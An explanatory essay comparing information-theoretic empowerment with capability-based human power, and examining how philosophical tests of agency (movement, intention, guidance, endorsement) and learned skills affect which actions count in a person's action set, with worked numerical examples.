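# Which actions count as a person's own when measuring human empowerment

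## How empowerment is measured and where the action set comes in

A measure of human empowerment puts a number on how much a person could bring about from their current situation, regardless of what they want. Somebody in a locked room scores lower than somebody in the street outside. Players of the board game Othello use a crude version of the idea, which they call mobility. Other things being equal, they prefer positions that give them more legal moves. In the 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, took mobility as one of their starting points and found the same pattern elsewhere. Sugar lets a bacterium survive long enough to reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They wanted one quantity to cover all of these cases. Their companion paper, *All Else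 Being Equal Be Empowered*, summarizes the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

That advice was for the animal or robot itself. Later work applied the measure to a human and asked a machine to keep the human's score high. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being, because no robot has a workable definition of "harm". In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from passing but cannot hurt the robot. The person's score is highest when the robot blocks the beam, so a robot that maximised the score would do this without a rule about lasers. The score drops when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way.

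Another argument for this kind of aim is that it is hard to find out what people want, because their goals change and their behaviour does not uniquely identify those goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore propose AI systems that look after people's ability to attain whatever they might come to want. Such a system still needs a model of how a person would act given each possible goal, but it does not estimate which goal the person actually has. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that a measure of empowerment would be useful even if no machine ever maximised it, because control can pass from people to AI systems through many small, unremarkable transfers, and a measure would help someone notice. They do not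 claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective on its own.

All of these proposals need an action set, which is a list of the things the person could do at a given moment. The score depends heavily on who drew up that list and how.

### Empowerment: what actions could tell an observer

The 2005 definition is based on mutual information, a quantity from communication theory. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that an observer who sees only the outcome of a person's action learns about the action. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose the person flips a coin to decide whether to set a lamp's switch to on or off. If the switch always works, the observer can tell its position from the lamp and learns 1 bit. If the wire is cut, the observer learns 0 bits. If the switch produces the wrong result one time in ten, the observer learns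 about 0.53 bits on average.

These figures depend on how the person happens to choose. Someone who always sets the switch to on gives the observer nothing to learn, even with perfect wiring. Klyubin and colleagues removed that dependence by taking the maximum over every possible way of choosing:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, or the sequence of actions over the coming steps, S is the state that follows, p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions, and I is the mutual information between A and S. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from A to S. The horizon is the number of steps the calculation covers.

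Because the score is a maximum, it describes what an agent could do. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that likes to stand at the edge of a cliff because it could jump, but never does. The distribution of actions that achieves the maximum is used to calculate the score, not to predict behavior. It usually involves a lot of deliberate randomness, which is not how people go about getting what they want.

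In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has one fixed result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the person can reach. Eight outcomes give 3 bits, and sixteen give 4. This follows from the definition of mutual information, which is the observer's uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the actions. The second term is zero here because the actions determine the outcome. The first is largest when the person makes every reachable outcome equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. Klyubin and colleagues calculated this for a walker on an endless square grid who can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps the walker can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. That is 5 cells after one step and 61 after five, so the walker's empowerment over five steps is 5.93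 bits.

Duplicate actions don't add to this count. A person with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has an empowerment of zero. The walker has 3,125 different sequences of five moves, but they lead to only 61 places.

The action set also puts a ceiling on empowerment. With |A| actions per step and a horizon of T steps, a person can choose among |A|^T sequences, so an observer can learn at most T × log₂|A| bits about their choices, and empowerment cannot exceed that number. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state this bound for a version in which the person observes what happens and adapts along the way, so adapting does not raise the ceiling. The ceiling matters most when there are few actions and the horizon is short. For the five-step walker it is 11.6 bits, far above the actual score, but a model that lists four actions and covers one step cannot yield more than 2 bits,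 and that maximum is the same for someone who runs a corner shop and someone who runs a central bank.

Adding actions to the list cannot lower the empowerment score as long as the old actions still have the same effects, because the maximisation can assign any new action a probability of zero.

Measuring empowerment also requires choosing which differences between outcomes count at the other end of the channel. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. These are the same action if only the visible page matters, but different actions if the feel of the moving hand matters too. They count what the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient has no control over it in this sense without perceiving the result. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) accordingly describe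 empowerment as covering both control and the ability to sense that control, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, speak of options that are both available and visible to the organism. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broader criterion, counting the whole sequence of world states.

What the walker perceives can change its empowerment score substantially, even when its five actions stay the same. In a grid with a box that the walker can push, the five-step score is 5.93 bits everywhere if the walker doesn't perceive where the box is. If it does, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box.

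### Capability-based power: what a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear reading in terms of goals, which they regard as a key part of what power means. Their alternative starts with a set of possible goals, each of them a set of world states that the person might want to be in. For each goal g it asks for C(g), the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, with a small discount for every step of delay. The score is then

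I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. The letter I, confusingly, now stands for individual power and no longer for mutual information. Goals out of reach add nothing. A person who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for sure scores log₂ k, the same as a deterministic empowerment calculation with k outcomes. The logarithm comes from a requirement that the scores of two separate, non-interacting situations should add up.

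The exponent ζ lets the score favor reliability. Suppose one person can pick either of two certain outcomes, and another can pick either of two coin tosses, the first landing on outcome A or B and the second on C or D. For the first person, two goals have C = 1, so the sum is 2 and the score is 1 bit. For the second, four goals have C = ½. With ζ = 1 the sum would again be 2, and both people would score the same. With ζ = 2 each goal contributes only ¼, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0. Heitzig and Potham think the person with certain outcomes should score higher, which requires ζ > 1. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, since an observer can always tell from the outcome which coin the person tossed.

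They justify setting ζ at exactly 2 by symmetry. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ k, which at ζ = 2 is exactly the negative of the score for full control. This reason is more tidy than compelling, but the choice does no harm, and the examples below use it.

Empowerment and capability-based power can rank the same two options in opposite orders. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an assistant chooses between two control panels for a person with four possible goals. The first panel has seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. The second panel can bring about any of the four goals on demand and gives 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first panel. Capability-based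 power is 2 bits for the second panel and minus infinity for the first, where no goal is attainable.

They designed that case to make the point. In 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, where every outcome counted as a goal and ζ was 1, the two measures ranked situations in partly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 (1 means identical rankings).

### Sixteen jars

A small example shows what the action set does. A person sits at a table in a room with sixteen jars on the shelves, and after one step exactly one jar is on the table. There are sixteen possible outcomes, each of which is also a possible goal. Unaided, the person can reach four of the jars and never drops or confuses them. The example has no discount for delay.

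Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so here it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For capability-based power, four goals have C = 1 and twelve have C = 0, so the sum is 4 for any value of ζ and the score is also 2 bits. A person who could put any of the sixteen jars on the table would score 4 bits on both measures, the maximum in this room.

If the modeller removes the reach for one jar from the list, perhaps because they think the person would need to stretch too far, both scores fall to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Listing each reach twice, once for each hand, leaves both scores at 2 bits, because the extra entries lead to the same four outcomes. If the modeller also counts the hand as part of the outcome, empowerment rises to 3 bits, while capability-based power stays at 2 bits unless someone adds goals such as "jar three, with the left hand".

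The measures also agree only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person is instead four times as likely to pick the intended jar as any particular wrong one, then with four jars in reach, each goal succeeds with probability 4/7, and capability-based power at ζ = 2 is about 0.39 bits. With all sixteen in reach, the probability falls to 4/19 because there are now fifteen wrong jars, and the score falls to about −0.50 bits. Empowerment rises from 2 bits to 4 if it is calculated in the usual way, which ignores such mistakes. Heitzig and Potham derive the best menu size for a person who errs in this way, and here it is about three jars. A longer action set can therefore lower a person's score on their measure, but it never lowers empowerment as long as the old actions work as before.

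### Who writes the list

The empowerment formula includes the action set explicitly, as the set of values that A can take. The other formula depends on it indirectly. C(g) is the probability of success under some model of how the person behaves, and in that model the person chooses from their action set. If an action is missing from the set, the modelled person never takes it, however useful it would be.

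Neither formula specifies which actions belong in the action set. Channel capacity merges actions that have the same effect, but it cannot add a missing action or remove one that belongs to somebody else. This was not a problem for Klyubin and colleagues, because their agents' actuators, the parts through which an agent acts, fixed the set. Heitzig and Potham treat both the action sets and the model of human behaviour as given parts of the AI system's world model, and leave the training of that model outside their paper. They do worry that the world model's level of detail, among other things, could introduce convenient inaccuracies, and with them wishful thinking about how much power people have. The approximations that experimenters use with AI assistants, including a discounted variant called effective empowerment, also don't specify which actions belong in the set.

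The gap is harmless for a simulated walker with five moves, but anyone measuring a human's empowerment has to settle at least three questions before calculating it.

The first is grain, or how finely actions are divided. "Put the third jar on the table" could be one entry in the action set or a long string of primitive actions, the smallest choices the model allows, such as single arm movements. If the horizon is one arm movement, the person in the example can't get any jar to the table in time and scores zero. If the whole reach instead counts as a skill, a learned routine that the person starts with one choice, the score returns to 2 bits.

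Which jars count may also depend on the person's means. A step stool would bring more jars within reach, but it may matter whether the stool is in the room or in a shop across town, and whether the person has the money to buy it.

The hardest case is a helper, such as a colleague or robot that might fetch the other twelve jars if asked. Adding the twelve requests to the action set, and assuming that the helper always complies, doubles the score to 4 bits, although the person's own reach has not changed. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates each agent's empowerment with the actions of all the others entered as noise, which can only weaken the link between what an agent does and what follows. Under that convention, whatever the robot fetches during the steps being scored adds nothing to the person's 2 bits.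 The robot can still raise the score beforehand, for instance by moving more jars to where the person can reach them. The paper defines an "altruistic" agent along these lines, as one that picks the action after which another agent's empowerment is highest.

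## Tests for whether an action belongs to a person

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) distinguishes the things he did one morning, such as washing, shaving and spilling his coffee, from the things that happened to him, such as being woken by the sound of a violin and stumbling on the edge of a rug. Philosophers of action have proposed several criteria for telling what a person does from what merely happens to them. Any of these could serve as an ownership test, a criterion for deciding which actions belong in a person's action set. The four criteria below are whether the person's body moves, whether they mean to do what they do, whether they guide the action as it happens, and whether they endorse the desire that moves them to act.

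### Bodily movement

People do most things by doing something else. They light a room by flicking a switch, and flick the switch by moving a finger, but they can move the finger without doing anything else first. In a 1965 paper, Arthur Danto called acts such as moving a finger basic actions. On his view, as Davidson reports it, a basic action can cause a further act, as when moving a hand causes the act of moving a stone.

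In "Agency" (1971), Davidson argues that causing a result by moving one's body is not a further act beyond the movement. When a queen kills a king by pouring poison in his ear, the movement of her hand causes his death, but it doesn't cause her to kill him. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, so moving her hand and killing the king are one action under two descriptions. Davidson concludes, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In 1979 he added that this sentence is misleading out of context, because moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body.

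Joel Feinberg called this stretching of descriptions the accordion effect. If a man moves his finger and this flicks a switch, lights the room and alerts a prowler, then he did all three, even if he had no idea that anyone was there. The effect applies only to agents. If Jones hits a ball through a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did. The effect is less reliable when someone else's decision intervenes. If Jones deliberately gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones did not shoot Clifford, and Davidson leaves open whether Jones killed him. Acting through an authorised representative raises a similar difficulty.

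Under the movement test, the action set contains the movements a person's body can make. Davidson includes standing still and mental acts such as deciding as movements. The lit room and the alerted prowler are outcomes. A modeller who also lists "flick the switch" and "alert the prowler" as actions has listed the same finger movement three times, and the duplicates add no bits. But if "alert the prowler" is listed as an action that always succeeds, the person gets credit for it even when there is no prowler.

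One objection is that the test splits ordinary activities into bodily movements and the events they cause. A passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) argues that walking, writing and skiing can't be divided this way. A person can walk only on a surface, and hammering is a way of moving one's body that extends beyond the body. Davidson had considered a similar objection about tying shoelaces. Most people can't make the right finger movements without laces, or describe those movements. He answers that they still know one true description, "the movements it takes to tie my shoes", and that this is enough. This answer works for an action set, provided that the model also includes the laces.

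McGinn's *Action and Trying* raises a stronger objection. A paralysed patient tries to move an arm, but it doesn't move. The arm is part of nature too, so perhaps all we ever do is try. Davidson's essay partly answers this by arguing that trying to do one thing is often just doing another, as when someone tries to turn on a light by flicking a switch. This does little to explain the case of a patient who can't move at all.

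McGinn's point changes the empowerment score. Suppose the patient's arm rises half the time when they try to lift it, and never otherwise. If the action set contains the movements "lift" and "don't lift", empowerment is 1 bit, because defining the actions this way assumes that the arm always moves as intended. If it contains "try to lift" and "don't try", the arm becomes part of the channel and the score drops to 0.32 bits, which clearly describes this patient better.

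### Intention

Davidson's test for agency builds on a point he credits to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), that one action can have many descriptions. An event is a person's action if they did it intentionally under at least one description. Someone who spills coffee on purpose has acted. Someone who spills it thinking it is tea has also acted, because they meant to empty the cup, but someone whose hand is jiggled by another person has not. Similarly, an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, did sink the *Bismarck*, but he would not be the agent if a wave had thrown him against the firing button.

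The action set therefore consists of whatever the person could set out to do, which excludes reflexes and stumbles. Side effects still count as consequences of those actions.

Davidson himself gave the hardest case in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally. So for a movement to be intentional, the right attitudes must cause it in the right way.

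David Armstrong proposed that the causes must follow the course of the person's own reasoning. This might rule out the case of a gunman who misses his victim but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. It doesn't rule out the climber's case, because what goes wrong there starts in his own mind. Davidson despaired of specifying the right way for reasons to cause an action. He gave up on the definition but still held that intentional actions are caused by the person's reasons.

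The climber poses less of a problem for defining an action set than for a theory of action. "Let go" belongs in his action set because he could do it on purpose. The nervous slip makes him less able to hold on reliably. With steady hands, he has two reliable options and 1 bit of empowerment. If his nerves loosen his grip one time in ten when he chooses to hold on, he has 0.76 bits.

### Guidance

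Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) identifies an action by what happens during a movement rather than by what caused it. As Carter explains, Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when it adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course. He counts a purposive movement as an action only if the person guides it. A pupil's widening as the light fades is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it.

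A person can guide something without doing anything to it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he doesn't touch the controls. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene.

This test gives the right answer about the climber, who is not guiding his fingers as they open. It also applies to creatures with no plans or opinions about themselves. Frankfurt argued that a spider can be active or passive with respect to its movements in the same sense that a person can.

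This test can easily be extended to options, because it already depends on what the person could do and hasn't done. Suppose the driver can brake, steer left, steer right or let the car roll. If each leads to a different place, his empowerment is 2 bits. If the brakes and steering have failed without his noticing, the car may take the same path and he may be just as content, but his empowerment is zero.

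The phrase "guided by the person" comes close to assuming what an ownership test should explain. The hand and the pupil both have mechanisms that correct errors, so the test needs a reason to count only the hand's movements as the person's own. Frankfurt can reply that we readily recognise the difference, even in spiders, without a theory of it. Although this is reasonable for hands and pupils, it is less convincing for a tic that someone can hold back for a minute but not for an hour.

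### Endorsement

A more demanding test comes from Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). People not only want to do things but also want particular desires to move them to act. Frankfurt calls these higher-level wants second-order volitions. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, but it always loses. He can therefore say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, although the desire is literally his. A second addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which prevails. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term he also applies to young children and animals.

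A modeller who used this test as a filter would remove "take the drug" from the unwilling addict's list of actions and keep those that came from a desire he endorsed.

Watson objects that a second-order volition is only another desire. Nothing makes it more the person's own than the desires it conflicts with, and the person might be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that when someone commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question. Watson answers that this is either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, not the desire's order, makes the desire the person's own. He would look instead to the person's values, meaning what they judge worth doing, which can differ from what they most strongly desire.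 He also notes that citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions.

Watson's argument is persuasive, but his replacement has the same drawback. It makes the empowerment score depend on what the person wants, and the score is supposed to be independent of that. Suppose the person from the previous section, with four jars in reach, comes to hate their craving for the sweets in one of them. An endorsement filter stops counting the reach for that jar and lowers the score, although their arms, the shelves and the jars have not changed.

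### Four cases compared

| Case | Movement | Intention | Guidance | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex: a knee jerk | Yes, if any movement counts | No | No | No |
| Habit: switching off the hall light in passing | Yes | Usually | Yes | Only if the person is content to act on it |
| Threat: handing a wallet to a robber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the person |
| Dictation: writing down somebody else's sentence | Yes | Yes, as taking dictation | Yes, for the pen | Depends on why they are writing |

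Only the movement test counts a reflex as the person's own action, and only in its crudest form, which treats every movement as an action. Davidson says that every action is a movement, but he relies on intention to exclude movements that aren't actions. A modeller who lists everything a body can do will wrongly include reflexes. If an involuntary jerk of the arm would knock a fifth jar onto the table, such a list gives the person five outcomes and a score of 2.32 bits. The person can choose only four of those outcomes, so the correct score is still 2 bits.

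A habit can pass the intention test, because Davidson allows that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. It passes the guidance test more clearly, since a person who reaches for a switch out of habit and misses will usually reach for it again. The endorsement test doesn't require reflection at the time either, since Frankfurt accepts that some people act as they want to without forethought, but it does exclude habits that people wish they could break.

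None of the tests captures what is wrong with a threat. A robbery victim moves, intends to hand over the wallet and guides the hand that does it. They may even endorse the desire to stay alive that motivates them. The threat harms them by changing what happens if they refuse. Without the robber, the victim can keep the wallet or give it away and then leave by any of three roads, which gives six outcomes, or 2.58 bits of empowerment. If the robber shoots anyone who refuses, the victim can leave by any of three roads without the wallet or die, which gives four outcomes, or 2 bits. Empowerment over the first step alone is 1 bit in both situations. The action set is the same, so the loss appears only when empowerment is measured over a longer horizon.

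Someone taking dictation intentionally writes down a sentence but does not intentionally assert it. They correct slips of the pen, while the speaker determines the words. They may be happy to be moved by the wish to do their job while disagreeing with every line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes different levels of action, with acting on a desire one identifies with as one of the more sophisticated. The disagreement is better seen as being about different levels of action than as four answers to one question. The writer's options, however, depend on whether they could have written something else.

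### Responsibility and available options

Much of this literature is about when people deserve praise or blame. Scanlon distinguishes what makes a desire or action truly ours from what responsibility requires, but finds that the two coincide for the unwilling addict. Empowerment differs from both because it concerns which options a person has now.

Frankfurt's 1971 essay has a good example of the difference, although he uses it for another purpose. Either of two switches can turn on a light. Two people, unaware of each other, each flick one at the same moment. Frankfurt says that each is fully responsible for the light's going on. But because each person's switch is enough to turn on the light, it goes on whatever the other person does, so each has zero empowerment over it.

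The separation goes back to Frankfurt's *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Something may guarantee that a person will act a certain way without helping to cause the action. Greenspan discusses one of his later examples, in which somebody decides to take a drug for its effects, unaware of an addiction that would have made them take it anyway. The addiction didn't cause the decision, and responsibility depends on what actually moved them. Similarly, according to *Book Review*, a reader's summary of Frankfurt's essays, he held that a threat doesn't excuse a person who actually acted because they intended to.

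Because of the backup, the person with the dormant addiction will take the drug whatever they decide, so they have one outcome and score 0 bits on a measure of options. Davidson points out that in such cases it is still up to the person whether they act intentionally. That may be enough for blame, but it adds nothing to empowerment unless the measure counts intentional and unintentional drug-taking as different outcomes.

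Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's views conflict, because the 1969 argument works only if the 1978 paper's account of action is wrong. Guidance requires the ability to intervene, which a backup that would override any intervention seems to remove. A defender could answer that the person still guides the small movements of the hand, even if the larger result is fixed. Whatever this conflict implies for the theory of responsibility, it supports using guidance as a test for options.

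To use any of these tests to define an action set, a modeller has to apply it to things the person hasn't done. "Did they do it intentionally?" becomes "Would they do it if they had reason to?" In "Freedom to Act", Davidson considers a similar rule, that a person can do something intentionally if they would do it given desires and beliefs that make it reasonable. He prefers this to "they would do it if they chose to", because Roderick Chisholm had objected that a person might be unable to choose. The example of the nervous climber shows that the rule fails as a strict definition, but it is still a sensible guide for deciding what to include in an action set.

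This test also handles Frankfurt's addicts correctly. The unwilling addict has every reason to refrain but takes the drug anyway, so refraining is not among his options. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would renew the craving if it faded. He may be responsible for taking the drug, since he has made the desire his own, but he would be just as unable to refrain if he changed his mind. Both therefore score 0 bits for this choice, which is correct as a measure of their options but would be a poor way to judge blame.

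The modeller must also decide how much the person has to know. In Davidson's broad sense, people can do whatever their intentional actions would bring about, even by luck. He remarks that we could all make a million dollars on the stock market if only we knew how. In a narrower sense, people can do only what they would succeed in doing if they wanted to. He thinks this is the sense that matters when we hold somebody responsible for failing to act.

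Standard empowerment uses the broad sense unless the action set prevents it. For example, a person might have one try at a lock with a thousand possible combinations and not know the right one. If the action set lists every combination, the maximisation can assign probability one half to the right one and one half to actions that leave the lock shut, which gives 1 bit. Capability-based power is practically zero, because a person who wanted the lock open would succeed one time in a thousand. The modeller can make empowerment match capability-based power by replacing the thousand entries with "try a number at random" and adding "open the lock" only when somebody tells the person the combination.

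## Primitive actions or learned skills

A person on an open grid takes ten steps, each north, south, east or west. There are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, just over a million, so the person's empowerment can be at most 10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits. But many sequences end in the same cell. Every step adds or subtracts one from both x + y and x − y, so after ten steps each has eleven possible values. The person can therefore end up in any of 11 × 11 = 121 cells, and their empowerment is log₂ 121, or 6.9 bits.

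Another modeller might use the actions the person lists when asked what they can do from here: go to the kitchen, go to the bathroom or go outside. If each of these skills takes ten steps, the person's empowerment over one choice is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The person and the number of steps are the same, and the three destinations are among the 121 cells.

Both calculations are correct. The larger score includes 118 other cells, most of which are probably just floor that nobody would choose for its own sake. The smaller score leaves out standing at the window, which this person could do but didn't mention.

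Primitive actions also have no obvious smallest size. Suppose a person can put a cup down anywhere along a shelf. If they are accurate to a thousandth of the shelf's length, they have about 10 bits of empowerment. If they are accurate to a millionth, they have about 20, though the extra precision doesn't help them get the cup onto the shelf. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a continuous world a state can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost no help to an agent with a task to do. In a world with a finite number of states, however, high empowerment guarantees some minimum ability to adapt to a task that the agent learns about later, as long as no kind of task is more likely than any other.

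### Fixed plans and reactive skills

The original calculation by Klyubin and colleagues treats the ten steps as a plan that the person fixes at the start and carries out whatever happens. This makes no difference on the open grid, where nothing unexpected happens, but it can matter a great deal when chance plays a part. Suppose a lamp comes on at random half the time, and the person can then press a button that reverses it. If they have to decide about the button beforehand, the lamp ends up on half the time either way, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If they can look at the lamp first, they can follow either of two routines, "make sure it's on" or "make sure it's off", so their empowerment is 1 bit.

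*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a larger example, in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square with a chessboard pattern. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other colour only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed plan soon loses track of which colour it is on. The researchers calculated empowerment exactly for fixed plans of one to six moves. It was low inside the square and fell as the plans got longer, so an agent maximising this score would stay out of the square. When they instead trained an agent to check its position before each move, it learned to reach many parts of the square.

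Most human skills are reactive in this way. Someone walking to the kitchen goes around a chair that wasn't there yesterday. In the options framework, AI researchers call such a skill an "option". De Cooman and Suykens (2025), who apply the framework to self-driving cars in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, define an option by the states in which it can start, a rule that selects a primitive action at every step, and a rule for when to stop. "Go to the kitchen" can start anywhere in the house, selects each step according to what is in the way, and stops at the kitchen door. A primitive action fits the same definition because it can start anywhere and stops after one step, so an action set can contain both skills and primitive actions.

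A skill can't take people anywhere they couldn't reach in the same time with primitive actions, provided they can react on the way. Each step of a skill is one of the primitive actions, so a person who chose the same actions one at a time, in response to the same events, would have the same chance of ending up in each place. Replacing reactive primitive actions with a list of skills can therefore lower the empowerment score but can't raise it. Replacing fixed plans with skills can raise it, as the lamp example shows.

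Skills extend the reach of a single decision. Suppose the person on the grid has a ten-step skill for walking to each of the 121 cells. Two decisions can then take them to any of 441 cells, which gives 8.8 bits, whereas two single steps reach only 9 cells, or 3.2 bits. But the whole difference comes from giving the skilled person ten times as long, since twenty primitive steps reach the same 441 cells. To compare people, a modeller should therefore measure the horizon in time rather than in decisions. The number of decisions still matters to the person, because planning twenty separate steps takes more thought than choosing two destinations.

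### Measures built on skills

Several groups have tried to use a learning algorithm to produce the list of skills. In Gregor and colleagues' method, an agent picks a skill at random and follows it until it ends. A neural network then estimates which skill the agent was following, based on where the agent ended up. The agent's reward is log q − log p, where q is the probability the network assigns to that skill at the end and p is the probability of picking it at the start.

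In one experiment the agent had 30 equally likely skills, so p was 1/30. A skill that ends where no other skill does gets a reward close to log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits, because the network can identify it. If two skills always end in the same place, the network can't distinguish them, and each gets about 1 bit less. The agent therefore learned skills that led to different parts of a grid, even though a random push threw it off course one time in five. The average reward is also an estimate of empowerment. Apart from sampling error, it can't be an overestimate, because the network can at best recover all the information about the skill that the final state contains.

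The score can easily be too low. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) notes that this version of the method requires the number of skills to be set in advance, which limits the score. An agent with 30 skills can't score more than about 4.9 bits, however large its world is. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes another problem, which Gregor and colleagues had already reported. When the agent reaches a new place, the network hasn't yet learned which skill leads there, so the agent loses reward for going. This discourages exploration, so a low score may only mean that the agent hasn't tried much yet.

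*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) defines a skillset as a set of skills together with the policy that turns each one into actions. The empowerment of a state is the largest score any possible skillset could achieve there. By this definition, the empowerment of the person on the grid who named three destinations is at least 6.9 bits rather than 1.6, because a larger skillset is possible even if the person doesn't have it.

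Finding this maximum takes a lot of computation. An earlier algorithm, Skillset Empowerment, may have to compare thousands of slightly different policies and try out many skills for each, which is practical only in a simulator. Levy and colleagues replace the simulator with a simpler learned model that predicts a compressed description of the final state. Their objective rewards skills for using different actions and subtracts a penalty when those actions lead to the same result. They report that their method learned skillsets about as large as those learned by the leading algorithm that had a simulator.

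In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that skill learning is not the same as empowerment. A skill-learning algorithm finds many different things to do from a given starting point, whereas empowerment compares starting points by how much an agent could do from each. Their method therefore trains two policies. The first learns skills, and its average score over eight randomly chosen skills estimates how empowered the agent is in its current state. The second uses that estimate as its reward and moves towards states where the estimate is high. In each training episode, the agent first moves to a promising state and then carries out one skill from there.

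In a walled arena, a simulated ant learned one policy for walking to the middle and another whose skills took it from there in different directions. When the researchers trained both policies from the same starting point, without switching from one to the other, the ant no longer reached the middle reliably.

They also tested the method in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making tools and defeating enemies. Without any reward for achievements, the agent consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of them per episode after a billion steps of training. The best earlier result for agents exploring without outside rewards was about 5.5, although that figure comes from another paper, not a side-by-side test. Early in training, some agents built shelters out of plants and crafting tables.

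Achievements are only a rough guide to empowerment. When Ji and colleagues left a normalising term out of the skill reward, the agent unlocked more than 9 achievements, but the reward no longer estimated empowerment. They also counted only the agent's inventory as an outcome. If they had included health and hunger, a skill for damaging the agent's own health could have raised the score.

These algorithms find skills that a program can learn in a simulated body after up to two billion steps of practice. They were not designed to measure human empowerment, and a person in the same position may have fewer or different skills. A modeller who wants to measure a person's empowerment still has to find out which skills that person has.

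### A lock without the code

Counting everything a body could do credits people with knowledge they don't have, as with the lock whose combination the person didn't know. If the lock has a six-digit code and the person gets one try, six presses on ten keys put the ceiling at 19.9 bits, but empowerment is still 1 bit because the only outcomes are open and shut. Capability-based power is still practically 0 bits, because a guess succeeds one time in a million. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves that empowerment always gives this kind of credit. The best mix of skills gives some probability to every state that any available policy could reach, so it includes the open lock as long as the right six key presses are in the action set.

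The capability-based score depends on how the modeller describes the person. In one proof, Heitzig and Potham assume a fully rational person who always takes the action most likely to attain the goal, given how the world actually works. Such a person would enter the right code immediately and score 1 bit. The score is near zero only if the model of human behaviour includes the person's ignorance of the code. Heitzig and Potham do list limited information among the reasons real people fall short of the best they could do.

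The difference would affect what a machine did to increase the person's score. Telling them the code raises their capability-based power from 0 bits to 1 but leaves their empowerment at 1 bit, so a machine maximising empowerment would have no reason to tell them.

People can sometimes open a lock without being told the code. An old lock with six dials might click whenever a dial reaches the right digit, and a person who knows to listen for the click needs at most ten turns per dial. If the lock doesn't click, they can still try every code, which takes up to 58 days at five seconds a try. They then have about a 0.3% chance of opening it in four hours and are certain to open it within two months. Whether "open the lock" belongs in the action set therefore depends on the routines the person knows and on the time horizon.

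Philosophers make similar distinctions about ability. In "Agents' Abilities" (2003), Alfred Mele says that he is able to golf, though he hasn't played for years, but that he isn't able to golf just now because he is in his office. He has what he calls a general practical ability to golf but lacks the specific one. In the options framework, a skill's rule for selecting actions corresponds roughly to the general ability, and the states in which the skill can start determine when the person also has the specific one. Empowerment at a given moment should count only specific abilities, so it should exclude golf for a golfer in an office unless the horizon is long enough for the golfer to reach a course.

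Mele also distinguishes being able to do something from being able to do it intentionally. Davidson similarly separates what people can bring about by luck from what they would succeed in doing if they wanted to. Anyone can throw a six with a fair die, but nobody can do it intentionally, and the same is true of opening the lock on one try.

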